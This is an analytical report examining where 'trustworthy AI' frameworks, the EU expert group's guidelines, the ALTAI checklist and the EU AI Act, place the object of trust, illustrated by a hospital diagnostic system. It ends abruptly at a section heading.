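# Where "trustworthy AI" policy frameworks locate the object of trust: system, developer or surrounding institutions

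## What trust is, and four questions to ask of a framework

Since about 2018, governments, standards bodies and companies have used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in documents that set out what they expect of artificial intelligence. These include guidelines, principles, frameworks, standards and, more recently, laws. They agree that AI should be trustworthy, but on little else. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, reviewed roughly a hundred guidelines and found that they differ on who or what people are supposed to trust, whose trust counts, and what makes AI deserve it. The review found no single principle that all the guidelines treated as the basis of trustworthiness.

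A hospital makes the disagreement concrete. A patient has a chest scan. An AI diagnostic system, which the hospital bought from a company and which a regulator allowed on the market, rates the shadow on her lung as harmless. Her doctor looks at the scan and the rating, tells her about both, and sends her home. She goes, because she trusts something. There are at least five candidates for the object of her trust, meaning the person, organization, thing or arrangement on which she places it:

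- The system. She counts on the software to tell a tumour from a scar.
- The developer. She counts on the company to have tested the software honestly, on patients like her, and to own up to faults it finds later.
- The hospital and the doctor. She counts on the hospital to have bought something suitable, and on the doctor to overrule the rating when it looks wrong.
- The certifier or regulator. She counts on whoever checked the product to have checked it properly, and to pull it from the market if it starts doing harm.
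- The whole arrangement. Engineers and policy writers often call this a sociotechnical system: a technology together with the people, organizations, rules and incentives that shape how it is built and used.

If the shadow turns out to be a tumour, it matters which of these she was trusting. The software may have performed as its makers documented, missing one tumour in twenty, but the doctor had never read the documentation. Or the doctor may have done everything right, but the company had left older women out of its tests.

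Regulators have practical reasons to take the last candidate on the list seriously, even though it can look like a way of avoiding the choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, has authorized more than 1,600 devices with AI functions. According to 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, it has hired the medical research non-profit ECRI to track how such devices perform in hospitals, using twelve months of operating data from those that join. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, explained that a device that did very well in testing before sale may behave quite differently with another hospital's patients and routines. So the same software might deserve trust in one hospital but not in another.

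### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin and adds that people rarely trust anyone with everything. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, an excerpt from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) says she might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, the patient could sensibly trust the system to spot tumours on a scan but not to decide whether she would want surgery. The phrase "trustworthy AI" only loosely specifies B and leaves out A and X, so anyone writing a framework has to fill them in.

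Trust also seems to involve more than counting on something to happen. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for much of the later debate, illustrates this with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who counted on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, because they had never depended on his good will. People who trust someone depend on that person's good will, so they "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

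People often rely on and trust someone at the same time. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he cares about his profits, and can also trust him to want his customers unharmed. The company that sold the diagnostic system is in the shopkeeper's position. The patient may rely on its fear of fines and lawsuits, and on Baier's account she can do this without trusting the company. If she learned that the company had hidden a known fault, she would have grounds to feel betrayed only if she had expected it to act from a better motive than fear.

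The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems that later philosophers have found with Baier's appeal to good will. For example, people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. These problems weaken Baier's explanation of how trust differs from reliance more than they weaken the claim that the two differ. Most philosophers still hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but disagree about what else it requires. A minority treat trust as a judgement that the risk of depending on someone is low, and don't distinguish it from reliance in this way.

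A fairly loose definition of trust is enough for reading policy documents. In this report, trust means an attitude of willingly depending on someone or something in a situation of risk. On many philosophical accounts, trust can be betrayed and not only disappointed. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will perform, with no attitude towards its motives or commitments. The definition of trust includes "or something" so that it doesn't rule out trust in machines. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) reports that many philosophers deny that anyone can properly trust a machine, but a definition that assumed this would make much of the policy literature wrong from the start.

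### Trust that is well placed

Trust is an attitude, and in the hospital it belongs to the patient. Trustworthiness, the quality of deserving trust, belongs to whatever she trusts. Either can exist without the other. O'Neill has built a long argument on this distinction, aimed at politicians and professionals who speak of "rebuilding trust" as though more trust were always better. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she writes, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She proposes that we aim instead to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy. Trust is well placed when it matches the trustworthiness of its object.

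With the diagnostic system as the object, there are four ways things can stand:

| | The patient trusts the system | The patient does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The system deserves trust | The hospital has tested it on its own scanners and patients, and the doctor knows where it fails. She accepts the rating. Her trust is well placed. | The tests are just as good, but she has read about AI blunders and insists that the doctor ignore the rating. A tumour that the system had flagged goes untreated. |
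| The system does not deserve trust | She hears that a regulator approved it and relaxes. Nobody has checked how it does on patients like her. | She asks whether anyone has tested it here, gets no answer, and wants a second radiologist to look. Her refusal is well placed. |

Both kinds of mismatch happen in medicine without any AI. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years with no medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they falsely believed it was more dangerous than measles.

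A campaign that only raises trust moves patients from the right-hand column of the table to the left. This benefits patients in the top row but exposes those in the bottom row to harm they had been avoiding. Campaigners can't tell which effect they are having unless they know which row they are in, and they can't learn that from measures of how much people trust AI. O'Neill says such figures are useful to political parties and advertisers who want to influence attitudes, but of little use to people deciding where to place their own trust. Those people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

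Permission to sell a device is some evidence in its favor, though probably weaker evidence than the patient supposes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search would miss studies that were neither registered nor published, and the finding does not show that the other 1,354 devices are bad. But there is hardly any public evidence on the outcomes patients care about most with which to place those devices in one row of the table or another.

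The person trusting must also be able to use the evidence. O'Neill holds that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, in which people ask questions, check answers and go back to whoever gave them. The patient cannot audit the software, but she can ask the doctor how often the system is wrong and see whether she gets a straight reply. She can't inspect the regulator either, so her checking has to stop at some point. O'Neill accepts this limit, and holds that nobody needs trust where there are guarantees or proofs.

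### Accountability

Some of the guidelines in Reinhardt's collection count accountability among the things that make AI trustworthy. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against", but deliberately defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an inspectorate or a professional tribunal. The consequences may be as informal as bad publicity, but if none are possible, the actor is only providing information.

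For a similar reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. If the company puts its test results on its website, it has informed the public, but no particular person or body is entitled to summon it and ask why the results leave out older women.

Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition also fits the hospital case. A disciplinary tribunal can call the doctor to account for the missed tumour and try to establish how far the doctor's own performance met professional standards. The hospital may have to answer to a court, and the company to the regulator. The problem of many hands, as Bovens calls it, is likely to be severe here, because the company can say the doctor made the final decision, the doctor can say the rating was reassuring, and the hospital can say it bought an approved product.

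Accountability is distinct from trust. A court can hold a company to account even if every patient in the country distrusts it, and a patient may completely trust a sister who answers to no forum. Past a certain point, supervision may even displace trust, because the more closely people monitor and constrain someone, the less they are trusting that person. Accountability is connected to trust indirectly. According to O'Neill, it gives people a reason to behave in a trustworthy way, and it can also produce evidence that outsiders use to decide whom to trust. It can provide the reason without producing useful evidence. Her example is the consent form, which doctors must get patients to sign and which many patients cannot understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability but gives the patient little evidence for deciding whether to trust the doctor, even when the doctor is perfectly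 trustworthy.

Engineers could not build accountability into a device either. The diagnostic system may produce a picture showing which part of the scan drove its rating, and a tribunal might want to see that picture, but it would be evidence in an account that somebody else gives. The system has no obligation to justify anything, and if the hospital switches it off after the missed tumour, the people who bought or sold it bear the loss. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also describes a looser sense of the word, accountability as a virtue, which is a readiness to act openly and answer for oneself that people praise in one another. This sense may explain why the word appears on lists of desirable characteristics, next to accuracy and security, but Bovens attributes the virtue to officials and organizations. Some critics charge the frameworks with conflating trust, trustworthiness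 and accountability, and readers need the definitions given here to judge that charge.

### The four questions

The same four questions go to every document that follows, from the EU expert group's guidelines to the recent laws aimed at developers:

1. What does the definition call trustworthy?
2. Who bears the duties?
3. Who produces the evidence, and who checks it?
4. Whose trust do the authors seek, and for what purpose?

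A framework's definition of trustworthy AI gives its official object of trust. Its duties often point to a different one, because only a person or an organization can carry out a duty or fail to. A framework may describe a trustworthy system throughout, yet address all its instructions to organizations such as companies and hospitals.

Evidence needs a separate question because whom the patient depends on is determined by who produces and checks the evidence, even if the framework's definition of trust names someone or something else. If the company tests its own product and nobody outside looks at the results, she is trusting the company. If a certifier is involved, part of her trust shifts to the certifier, and somebody then has to ask who pays the certifier and who checks its work.

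As for purpose, Reinhardt found that most guidelines treat trust as a means, something AI needs before society can benefit from it. Several frameworks openly aim to increase uptake, the spread of AI use. They also differ in whether they seek the trust of the general public, customers or, in health care, sometimes doctors. The purpose affects what counts as success. In the bottom right-hand corner of the table, a patient refuses to depend on a system that nobody has tested on people like her. Her refusal is a good result if the goal is well-placed trust, but an obstacle if the goal is uptake.

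A document may answer the four questions differently, and that isn't necessarily a mistake. People call a bridge safe, for example, and assign the duties to its engineers. The mistake is to use an answer to one question as the answer to another, as when someone tells a patient that a system is trustworthy after checking only that the company keeps its paperwork in order.

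## The EU expert group's guidelines, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), they came from 28 countries and 44% were women. Nathalie Smuha is a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, so this is an insider's account.

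The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018, received responses from more than 500 commenters, and published the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. In July 2020 it added a checklist for companies and other organizations. Both the Guidelines and the checklist were voluntary, although the Guidelines later influenced the EU's AI Act.

### From the draft to the final text

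Between the draft and the final guidelines, the group substantially changed its account of what people are supposed to trust. The ethics seem to have changed less. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's blog post, described the final text as keeping many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined framework, which seems fair for the ethics.

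The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists three objects of trust in AI: the technology, "through the way it is built and used"; the rules, laws and norms that govern AI; and the business and public governance models of AI services, products and manufacturers. The patient with the shadow on her lung might be trusting the diagnostic software, the law on medical devices, or the way the software company and the hospital are run. The list doesn't include her doctor, and it includes the company's engineers only in the clause about how the technology is built and used.

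The group did not stick to this list even within the draft. In the summary, it promises Europeans the benefits of AI "if they can trust the technology", without mentioning laws or governance. The definition of trustworthy AI also shifts from what people do to the technology itself. Its first component is that the development, deployment and use of AI should have an "ethical purpose", and its second is that AI should be technically robust and reliable.

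| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people need before they develop and use AI | "Trust is a prerequisite" | "Trustworthiness is a prerequisite" |
| What has to be worthy of trust | AI | AI systems "and the human beings behind them" |
| What trust in AI is trust in | The technology; the rules, laws and norms that govern it; business and public governance models | The technology and the whole sociotechnical system around it, with all its actors and processes |
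| Components of trustworthy AI | An ethical purpose; technical robustness | AI should be lawful, ethical and robust |
| Definition of trust | None | A glossary entry borrowed from a business journal |
| Requirements | Ten, in alphabetical order from accountability to transparency | Seven, with accountability last |

The change from "trust" to "trustworthiness" is an improvement by O'Neill's standard, because a company can win trust with a good advertisement but has to test its software properly to deserve it. The new sentence is less plausible than the old one as a description, though. People develop, deploy and use untrustworthy systems all the time, so the group must have meant that they shouldn't.

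Its reason for saying so stayed nearly the same. Both versions say that uptake of AI may suffer if AI is not "demonstrably worthy of trust". But uptake depends on what patients and hospitals believe about AI, so this gives companies a reason to look trustworthy as well as to be trustworthy. The word "demonstrably" narrows the gap between looking trustworthy and being so, if somebody competent checks the demonstration.

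The added phrase "the human beings behind them" means that people must deserve trust too. In the hospital case, these people include the managers who decided which patients to test the software on. The phrase fits the doctor less well, since the doctor had no part in making the software and stands between it and the patient.

### The whole sociotechnical system

The group does account for the doctor in the introduction to the final text, where it claims more broadly that trust concerns the sociotechnical system as well as the technology's own properties. It compared AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety. Few airline passengers understand jet engines. They rely on airlines to maintain the planes, air traffic controllers to stay alert, and investigators to find the causes of crashes. The group held that trustworthy AI similarly requires the trustworthiness of "all actors and processes"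 in the system's sociotechnical context, throughout its life cycle.

A footnote lists what such systems contain: humans, state actors, corporations, infrastructure, software, protocols, standards, governance, existing laws, oversight mechanisms, incentive structures, auditing procedures, reporting of best practices, and "others". The list includes all five candidates from the hospital. It is realistic, but it mixes things that can break a promise to the patient, such as corporations, with things that can only be good or bad, such as protocols. Incentive structures are especially awkward, since on Baier's account a patient who counts on the company's fear of fines is only relying, not trusting.

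The group also left open whether an arrangement can be trustworthy when some of the actors in it are not. Its phrase about all actors suggests that one dishonest supplier would make the whole arrangement untrustworthy. The comparison with aviation suggests otherwise, since flying is safe partly because a second mechanic inspects the first one's work. The difference matters to the patient, who has no hope of checking every actor herself. She can do without an honest company if the regulator is good enough at catching dishonest ones, but not if every actor has to be trustworthy.

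The draft treated laws as an object of trust in their own right, but in the final text they are an item in the footnote and underlie the first of three components, that AI should be lawful. AI can comply with a law that doesn't deserve trust. If the rules for medical devices allowed a company to leave older women out of its tests, the diagnostic system could be lawful and the patient's trust in the law would still be misplaced. The group gave practical guidance only on the other two components, that AI should be ethical and robust, and assumed that everyone would obey the law.

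### A borrowed definition of trust

The draft's glossary, which the group described as incomplete, had no entry for trust. For the final version, the group took a definition from an article by Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang (2018) in the *Cutter Business Technology Journal*. Under this definition, trust is a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both.

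The group took its definition of trust from a business journal, an unexpected source for a group that included ethicists, given how much philosophers have written about trust. The definition is still usable. Most accounts of trust include willingness to depend on someone in a risky situation, and it is sensible to want to know whether a doctor or a company is competent, predictable and benevolent, and has integrity. The definition works less well for machines, because a patient can believe that a diagnostic system is competent and predictable, but she would be confused if she believed that it was benevolent or had integrity.

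The group seems to have noticed this, because it later concedes in the same entry that trust is usually not "a property ascribed to machines". It explains that the document aims to stress that people should be able to trust that AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and to extend this trust to everyone and everything involved in the systems' life cycle.

This explanation creates two new difficulties. First, the group needed an account of trustworthiness, the word it had substituted for "trust" in its own introduction. Second, trusting that a system is robust is different from trusting the system. The patient who trusts that the software is accurate has a belief about it, perhaps because the doctor told her so, and if the belief is false she may feel let down by the doctor. On a generous reading, the glossary entry therefore comes close to the position that people rely on AI systems and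 trust the people responsible for them. That position would have been clear, but the group did not take it and continued to write about trustworthy AI systems. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI".

### Seven requirements for systems

Chapter II of the final text turns the principles into seven requirements "that AI systems should meet":

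1. human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
2. technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and a plan for when something goes wrong
3. privacy and the governance of data, including its quality and who may have access to it
4. transparency, which includes being able to trace and explain what the system does
5. diversity, fairness and non-discrimination, including the avoidance of unfair bias
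6. the well-being of society and the environment, with future generations in mind
7. accountability, including audits and redress

The guidelines call for the trustworthiness of all actors and processes in their introduction, but their requirements officially apply to the AI system again. This makes sense for technical robustness, because an engineer can run a diagnostic system on ten thousand scans and count the tumours it misses. The miss rate may differ for another hospital's patients, however.

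Some of the later requirements make less sense when applied to AI systems themselves. The Commission's summary, machine-translated into French as *Lignes directrices en matière d’éthique pour une IA digne de confiance*, says that AI systems should involve the relevant stakeholders throughout their life cycle, but software can't consult patients, for example. Under transparency, the summary also mentions business models, which belong to companies and had been on the draft's list of things to trust. The English page says that systems must meet the requirements to be deemed trustworthy, while the French uses *fiables*, "reliable". This is presumably an accident of the translation software, but "reliable" is arguably the better word for what anyone can establish about a system by testing it.

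Of the seven requirements, accountability is the hardest to treat as a property of the AI system itself. The Commission summarizes it as putting mechanisms in place to ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes, with auditability and accessible redress. Suppose two hospitals buy the same diagnostic system, but only one lets outside auditors read its logs and has a complaints office that can reopen a diagnosis. Only that hospital's patients have a way to make someone answer for a missed tumour, so whether the system meets the requirement depends on facts about the hospital. Much the same is true of human oversight, which depends on whether a hospital gives its radiologists ten minutes or forty seconds for each scan.

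The group could reply that "AI systems should meet" is shorthand, and there is good evidence for this in Chapter II, which assigns roles to people: developers should apply the requirements when designing systems, deployers should ensure that the systems they use and the services they offer meet them, and end-users and the wider public should be able to ask for them to be upheld. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of the later checklist, likewise treats lawfulness, ethics and robustness as three domains of governance that need different kinds of management, and adds that trustworthy AI raises managerial and organizational questions beyond them.

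So the group probably understood that people have to meet the requirements. The shorthand can still mislead someone who hasn't read Chapter II. A hospital that hears "this system meets all seven requirements" from a salesman may conclude that accountability comes with the product.

### What the checklist examines

The final Guidelines included a trial assessment list, a set of questions meant to make the requirements practical. Organizations tested it between June and December 2019. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, over 350 stakeholders took part, and the group published its revised list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a web version, describes the revision as shorter and easier to understand, with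 fewer adjectives open to interpretation and a clearer distinction between legal obligations and recommendations. According to this introduction, the list is meant to help assess whether "the AI system" complies with the seven requirements.

The questions on accountability are a good test of that description, because accountability is the requirement that is hardest to apply to a system. Century Associates (2020) reprinted four of them, on mechanisms for auditing, independent audits, monitoring and redress. The table paraphrases these and the list's other main questions on accountability, and sorts them by what someone would have to examine to check the answer.

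| What the organization must ask itself | What the question examines |
|---|---|
| Have we made the system auditable, for example by tracing how we developed it, recording where the training data came from and logging what it does? | The organization's records, and the system's logs |
| Can independent third parties audit the system? | The system, and the organization's willingness to open it up |
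| Have we planned for outside guidance or third-party audits? | The organization's plans for using an outside body |
| Have we organized training on risks, and does it cover the law? | The organization |
| Have we considered setting up an ethics review board? | The organization |
| Do we have a process for monitoring the system against this list? | The organization |
| Can suppliers, users, workers and others report risks or biases to us? | The organization |
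| If the system can harm individuals, have we built in redress from the design stage? | The organization's procedures, and possibly the system's design |

Only three of the eight questions require checking the software, and each of those also requires an answer about the organization. None of the eight requires checking an outside body. An auditor appears as someone who could come, or whom the organization has planned to invite. The group does not ask what the auditor found, who paid for the audit, or whether the auditor was competent. The company that sells the diagnostic system could truthfully answer yes to every question before any outsider had examined the system, and the patient would know only that an audit is possible.

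Even a yes answer to a question in ALTAI, the group's assessment list, is hard to grade. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that ALTAI divides accountability into auditability and risk management, and that little research exists on how to evaluate AI systems for either. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article about AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and argues that answering yes or no isn't enough. It says designers also have to justify why they chose one safeguard over another, and that they need experts from several fields to do this.

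A careful hospital would collect evidence that is just as mixed for other requirements. For human oversight, a table in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests four kinds: controls that let a clinician overrule the system, displays of how uncertain it is, policies for escalating doubtful cases, and training materials. The controls and displays are part of the product, but the policies and training belong to the hospital, and the company can't supply them by improving the software.

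The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* explains the web tool's colour code. Questions on a white background describe features of the AI system, and red text lets users rate their organization's compliance with each requirement. When they finish, users get a chart of how far "the AI system" and its use adhere to the seven requirements. The chart presumably draws on the red ratings, so it would present users' judgements about their organization as an assessment of their system.

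### Critics and a defence

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, give a political explanation of why "trustworthy AI" is so hard to define. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups who disagree can all support it. Their example is "sustainability", which can attract both people who want greener growth and people who want less growth.

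Stamboliev and Christiaens read "trustworthy AI" as a term that serves a coalition of three groups by offering something to each: lawful AI for lawyers, ethical AI for ethicists, and robust AI for industry and its technical experts. They argue from a close reading of the Guidelines that industry's demands dominate, and that ethicists face an unpleasant choice. They can serve as a seal of approval for what companies want to do, or they can accept that ethics and industry are in conflict and fight it out politically.

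If the purpose was to keep everyone's agreement, that would help explain the changes between the draft and the final text, since the easiest way to revise a disputed list of things to trust would be to add to it. The footnote on sociotechnical systems is a very long list. Engineers can read the final text as describing trust in software, and civil servants can read it as describing trust in oversight.

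The claim that industry dominates is harder to judge. The draft contains some support for it, such as the group's wish to develop "a unique brand of AI" and its assurance that the guidelines are not meant to stifle innovation. But the argument is weak where it assigns robustness to industry, because the group's final definition of robustness covers social as well as technical matters, and a patient has at least as much interest in accurate diagnostic software as the company does. Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge that treating ethics and industry as separate camps is a simplification, but defend it on the grounds that the Guidelines make the same assumption.

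The guidelines may also be vague because the 52 people who wrote them had to agree on the text. Smuha reports that the members, like the commenters, disagreed among themselves. They split over whether to mention artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, and over whether the tone was too negative or too optimistic. Committees that have to agree on a text often leave the hard parts vague. This doesn't refute the political reading, since a formula that nobody objects to is roughly what Laclau had in mind, but it means the vagueness alone is little evidence that industry got its way.

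In *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, Rieder, Simon and Wong note that some people see the Guidelines as an important step in governing AI and others see them as a distraction from real regulation. They examine the concept of trustworthy AI against the philosophical literature on trust and discuss what people would have to know, and what morality would require of them, to achieve it in practice. They end by calling for a "trustworthy AI culture" that protects foundational values.

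Only people and organizations have a culture in this sense, so the proposal moves the object of trust from the system towards the people around it. The expert group had already gone some way in this direction in its draft by advising organizations to make trustworthy AI part of their culture. A hospital can test software and read a company's policies, but the company's culture is much harder for an outsider to see, and companies describe their own in flattering terms.

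Smuha's defence starts from the group's recognition that, because the Guidelines were voluntary, signing up to them could become an "empty PR-exercise". The group therefore set out what developers and deployers should do instead of writing another list of principles, which is why the chapters move from abstract rights to concrete questions. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the Guidelines' practical nature.

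Concrete questions make it harder for a company to sign up without thinking, but the company can still answer them in its own favour. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that ALTAI was not mandatory and that companies had no self-certification scheme to signal that they followed it. The lack of such a scheme limited ALTAI's PR value at first.

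A stronger defence of the Guidelines is that the group wrote two documents for different audiences. Smuha explains that the Guidelines were for practitioners, while the policy and investment recommendations were for the EU institutions and member states. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the Guidelines for giving regulators nothing to do. Although their introduction describes the whole sociotechnical system, they were never meant to set out the duties of everyone in it.

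Smuha also states the definition more carefully than the Commission does. Smuha writes that "the actors and processes involved in AI systems" should be lawful, ethical and robust, while the European Commission's official web page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), applies those three terms to "trustworthy AI". If the group had used Smuha's wording throughout, much of the tension between the introduction and Chapter II would have disappeared. But on the same page as this definition, Smuha also describes the seven requirements as ones "that AI systems should take into account", which only the systems' makers and users could do.

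### The four answers

1. **What does the definition call trustworthy?** AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The introduction and glossary extend this to every actor and process around the system, and the requirements then go back to the system.

2. **Who bears the duties?** People and organizations that develop AI, deploy it or use it in their work. Smuha quotes the group's definition of these "AI practitioners", which leaves out end-users and consumers. It takes in the company, the hospital and the doctor, and asks nothing of the patient. The draft counted governments among its addressees because they too can develop, deploy or use AI, so a regulator would have duties under it as a user of AI, but not as the body that approves the diagnostic system. These are duties in a weak sense, as nobody can enforce them.

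3. **Who produces the evidence, and who checks it?** The organization does both, unless it chooses to bring in someone else. The web version of ALTAI keeps the results confidential to the organization that filled it in, and the experts give no guarantee that a system assessed with it complies with the requirements. In Bovens's terms there is no forum. The company answers questions about itself, and no one has the right to see the answers, let alone impose consequences. The patient who trusts a system on the strength of an ALTAI assessment is trusting the company's judgement of its own work.

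4. **Whose trust do the authors seek, and for what purpose?** Mainly that of users, citizens and consumers. In the draft, user trust leads to broader uptake, and uptake helps Europe to compete. The group hoped for better lives as well, and described AI as a means to well-being and not an end in itself. It expected these aims to go together. It did not discuss what should happen when they conflict, as they do when the patient's best course is to refuse an untested system. The Commission's communication welcoming the final text came out on the same day under the title *Building Trust*, even though the group had just replaced "trust" with "trustworthiness" in its own key sentence.

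## The EU AI Act: trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The expert group could only advise companies and hospitals. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* observes that other governments, too, had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. In June 2024 the EU adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, a binding law that bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. The system that rated the shadow on the patient's lung as harmless is one of these.

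### From an "ecosystem of trust" to Article 1

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper setting out plans for legislation. Like the expert group, the Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI, and it named lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace the AI Act back to this diagnosis. The Commission proposed to build an "ecosystem of trust" through regulation, so that citizens would have the confidence to take up AI applications.

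The word "ecosystem" suggests the whole arrangement around the patient, including companies, inspectors and courts. The Commission wanted people to trust this arrangement so that they would use the products. It also said it was "essential" that public services, especially health care and transport, start using AI "rapidly". A public hospital was therefore supposed both to protect its patients from bad AI systems and to buy AI systems quickly.

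The Commission kept both aims, more uptake and control of the risks, in its 2021 proposal for the Act. In the adopted version, the legislators put uptake into Article 1, under which the Act is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3 defines dozens of terms, but not "trust" or "trustworthy". The expert group's seven requirements remain only as non-binding principles in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The best way to find out what the Act means by "trustworthy" is therefore to look at what a company has to do before it may sell a high-risk system.

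### The hospital's system under the Act

Suppose the company first sells its diagnostic system in the EU in late 2028, when the Act's duties for such products will apply.

The first step is to classify the system. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under certain EU safety laws. Software that helps diagnose cancer, for example, generally needs such a check under the EU's medical device law. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications. The classification depends on the product's intended purpose, which the company states, so a company that described its diagnostic software as a tool for filing scans might avoid the whole procedure. Regulators can challenge a false description, but at this step the patient depends mainly on the company's word about what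 its product is for.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, covers risk management. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It has to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control what it can't remove, and inform the hospital about the rest. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Other articles cover the data and require the company to look for biases likely to affect people's health. A company that left older women out of its tests would have trouble showing that it had looked for such biases.

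Some risk will remain after the provider takes measures to reduce it, and Article 9 allows this only if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The legislators didn't specify who judges this or by what standard. The provider judges first, because it has to make sure that its system complies.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable is difficult. If a system for detecting tumours misses one in twenty, the company that developed it might call that acceptable because radiologists working alone miss two in twenty. It would be less acceptable if radiologists stopped looking carefully at scans the system had rated as harmless. The system might also miss one tumour in thirty overall but one in eight among older women. Tests can establish these figures, but not whether a good average makes up for a bad result in one group. Patients have to trust the company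 for both the figures and the judgment about them, at least until somebody else examines them.

Before the patient's system can be sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Providers can assess some products themselves, but others, including hers, need an outside body. For medical devices that need an outside check, this is a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated for this work. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the assessment of a medical device also covers the AI Act's requirements and the company's quality management. The notified body can therefore reject the company's view of which risks are acceptable, so the patient relies on the notified body's judgment as well as the company's.

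Notified bodies have reasons to be lenient, because the companies they assess choose and pay them. Laux and colleagues warn that they may cater to AI companies to win repeat business. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent and impartial, but Laux and colleagues doubt that a legal requirement is enough, particularly if a few large AI developers come to dominate the market for these checks. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can need a notified body. The makers of other systems on the list, such as programs that sort job applications, assess their own products.

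Once the system has passed its assessment, the company itself signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which is also used on products such as toys and toasters. The mark is the company's declaration that the product meets the EU requirements that apply to it. If a notified body was involved, its number appears next to the mark. The patient will probably never see the mark, because on software it may be in a menu, but the hospital's buyers will see it and may ask fewer questions of their own as a result.

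The Act also gives duties to the hospital, as a deployer. It must follow the company's instructions, assign oversight to competent, trained people with real authority, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it finds a serious risk. Here the patient depends on the hospital and the doctor. Providers and deployers also originally had to work towards a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The Omnibus has softened this duty, so they must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level. A hospital could meet this duty by offering a good course even if the patient's doctor remembered little of it, although the separate duty on oversight is stricter.

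Market surveillance begins after the sale. The company collects data on how the system performs, and national authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take a product off the market. That makes each authority a forum in Bovens's sense, but it can act only on problems it learns about. A missed tumour may come to light a year later in a different hospital, where nobody knows that an AI system rated the scan. At this last step the patient depends on the authority to act and on doctors and companies to report what went wrong.

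### The argument of Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt

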